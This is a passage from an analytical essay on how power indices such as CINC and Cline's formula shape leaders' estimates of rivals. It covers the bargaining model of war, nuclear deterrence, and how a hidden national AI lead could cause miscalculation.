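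In the model, leaders hold on to an old estimate until a war or another crisis forces them to think again. When a rival gains strength, they give the new information a weight of only 2 percent:

new estimate = 0.98 × old estimate + 0.02 × current score

If a rival's share of power jumped from 20 to 40 percent and stayed there, leaders who corrected 2 percent of their remaining error each year would put it at only about 22 percent five years later. The 2 percent rate is an assumption, but if leaders are even roughly this slow, an accurate index wouldn't quickly correct their beliefs about an AI lead. An obvious shock, such as a successful cyberattack, might do so overnight.

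By 1914 German leaders feared Russia's recovery. Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a chance. The Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, later said that even with French support, Russia would have been clearly inferior to Germany and Austria until 1917 or 1918.

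These two men roughly agreed on the balance of power and on how it was changing, which fits a commitment problem better than a dispute about relative strength. But German leaders misjudged Russia's willingness to fight, which no index of population and steel could have measured. When Russia warned in July that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, they suspected a bluff. Jagow wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

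### Do leaders look at indices?

German leaders had no CINC scores in 1914. They judged Britain by its warships and wealth, and reached conclusions that differed from the index. A president today is also unlikely to check CINC scores before a crisis. This is a good reason not to blame an index directly for a war.

Intelligence services do use such measures, however. Ray Cline was the CIA's deputy director for intelligence from 1962 to 1966 and later ran the State Department's intelligence bureau. In *World Power Assessment 1977* he proposed the formula

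Pp = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Cline's formula estimates a country's perceived power from its population and territory, economy, military strength, strategic purpose and national will. Cline rated the Soviet Union about twice as powerful as the United States. The Soviet Union broke up 14 years later, partly because of costs that his formula didn't deduct.

The formula can produce such a result because its second bracket multiplies all of a country's resources by an analyst's opinion of its strategy and determination. If two countries have identical resources, but the analyst gives one 0.7 for S + W and the other 1.4, the second comes out twice as powerful. In 1977, two years after the fall of Saigon, an American could easily have been pessimistic about the national will.

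Cline's rating didn't lead to war, which is consistent with the bargaining model, since a state that underrates itself demands less. The more likely harms were unnecessary spending and worry. The book proposed a new American grand strategy, including an "All-Oceans Alliance", so Cline clearly meant it to influence policy.

The US National Intelligence Council publishes long-range assessments for the government around the start of a presidential term. *Global Trends 2030* (2012) used the council's own index, which combined GDP, population, military spending and investment in technology, and projected that Asia would have more power than North America and Europe combined by 2030. Like GDP, this index would largely miss a much better AI model that a company kept for its own use.

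*The Sino-American dispute for world hegemony* (2025), an article in a Brazilian army journal, shows that Cline's formula is also still in use, applying it to the United States and China. Indices like these probably influence leaders mainly through briefings and a general sense of which countries are rising. That is a weaker influence than in the worked example, where the rival converts a score directly into a probability. But officials who absorb a ranking this way may never learn what it left out.

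### Nuclear weapons

Many scholars think that nuclear weapons make misjudgments about relative power much less dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), another paper by Fearon, notes that peace among the major powers has coincided with the nuclear age. In the bargaining model, misjudgments are less dangerous when war is more costly. Two estimates of a probability can't differ by more than 1, so once the combined costs of war exceed the value of the stake, no disagreement about who would win can eliminate the bargaining range. The costs of a nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost anything governments argue about.

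This is a strong argument against deliberate all-out war, but it doesn't rule out smaller conflicts. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. If each side would lose the equivalent of only 0.02 of the stake from a cyberattack and the response to it, estimates that differ by more than 0.04 would rule out a settlement. Many early uses of an AI lead would probably fall into this category. Each side might also misjudge how far the other was prepared to escalate.

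AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. If a state believed that its AI could locate a rival's missile submarines or disrupt the rival's launch orders, it might expect to escape most of the retaliation and so expect war to be less damaging. Even if the rival only feared that this was possible, it could put its weapons on higher alert or let junior commanders fire them. No country has shown that it can disarm another in this way, but a mistake about AI would do the most harm in this case.

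### Would better measurement lower the risk?

Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022) argue in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* that governments react to their image of a rival, and that a more accurate image would reduce uncertainty, make the rival seem less threatening and lower the risk of conflict. On their own index, which combines economic output, population, military investment, nuclear weapons and diplomatic ties, China overtakes the United States before 2060 in 26 of 29 scenarios, most often in the early 2040s. They want Americans to see this as the result of long-term trends rather than hostile intentions.

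They have good reason to want better measures. CINC put China ahead of the United States as early as 1995, when few people in either country would have agreed. Moyer and colleagues also point out that Beckley's measure rated Kuwait 30 percent more powerful than Iraq in 1990, the year Iraq overran it in about two days.

Better measurement helps most when both sides lack the same information. If American and Chinese officials disagree about the size of China's economy because one side uses market exchange rates and the other purchasing power parity, a common method could bring their estimates closer together. A hidden AI lead is different because the leading side has the missing information and doesn't want to share it. Moyer and colleagues' index has no component for AI. If it became the standard, a rival might trust it more than it trusted CINC and be just as wrong about the lead.

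Even a perfect measure would not solve the commitment problem. A forecast that China will overtake the United States in the 2040s gives American officials reason to expect their position to worsen. Moyer and colleagues acknowledge that trying to prevent a self-fulfilling prophecy can help create one. Their forecast describes a slow change, which gives both governments decades to adjust. If a measure of AI showed that one country would be far ahead within two years, the other would have much less time to adjust and a stronger reason to act.

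Fearon mentions that a rising state could give up or limit part of its new strength so that others have less reason to attack it. European powers used to do something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Chips are easier to transfer than population or industrial skill, so a leading state could in principle let a rival buy or rent enough of them to slow the shift in power. But the rival might use them to catch up, and the leading state couldn't easily get them back. The United States is doing the opposite by tightening its limits on China's access to chips.
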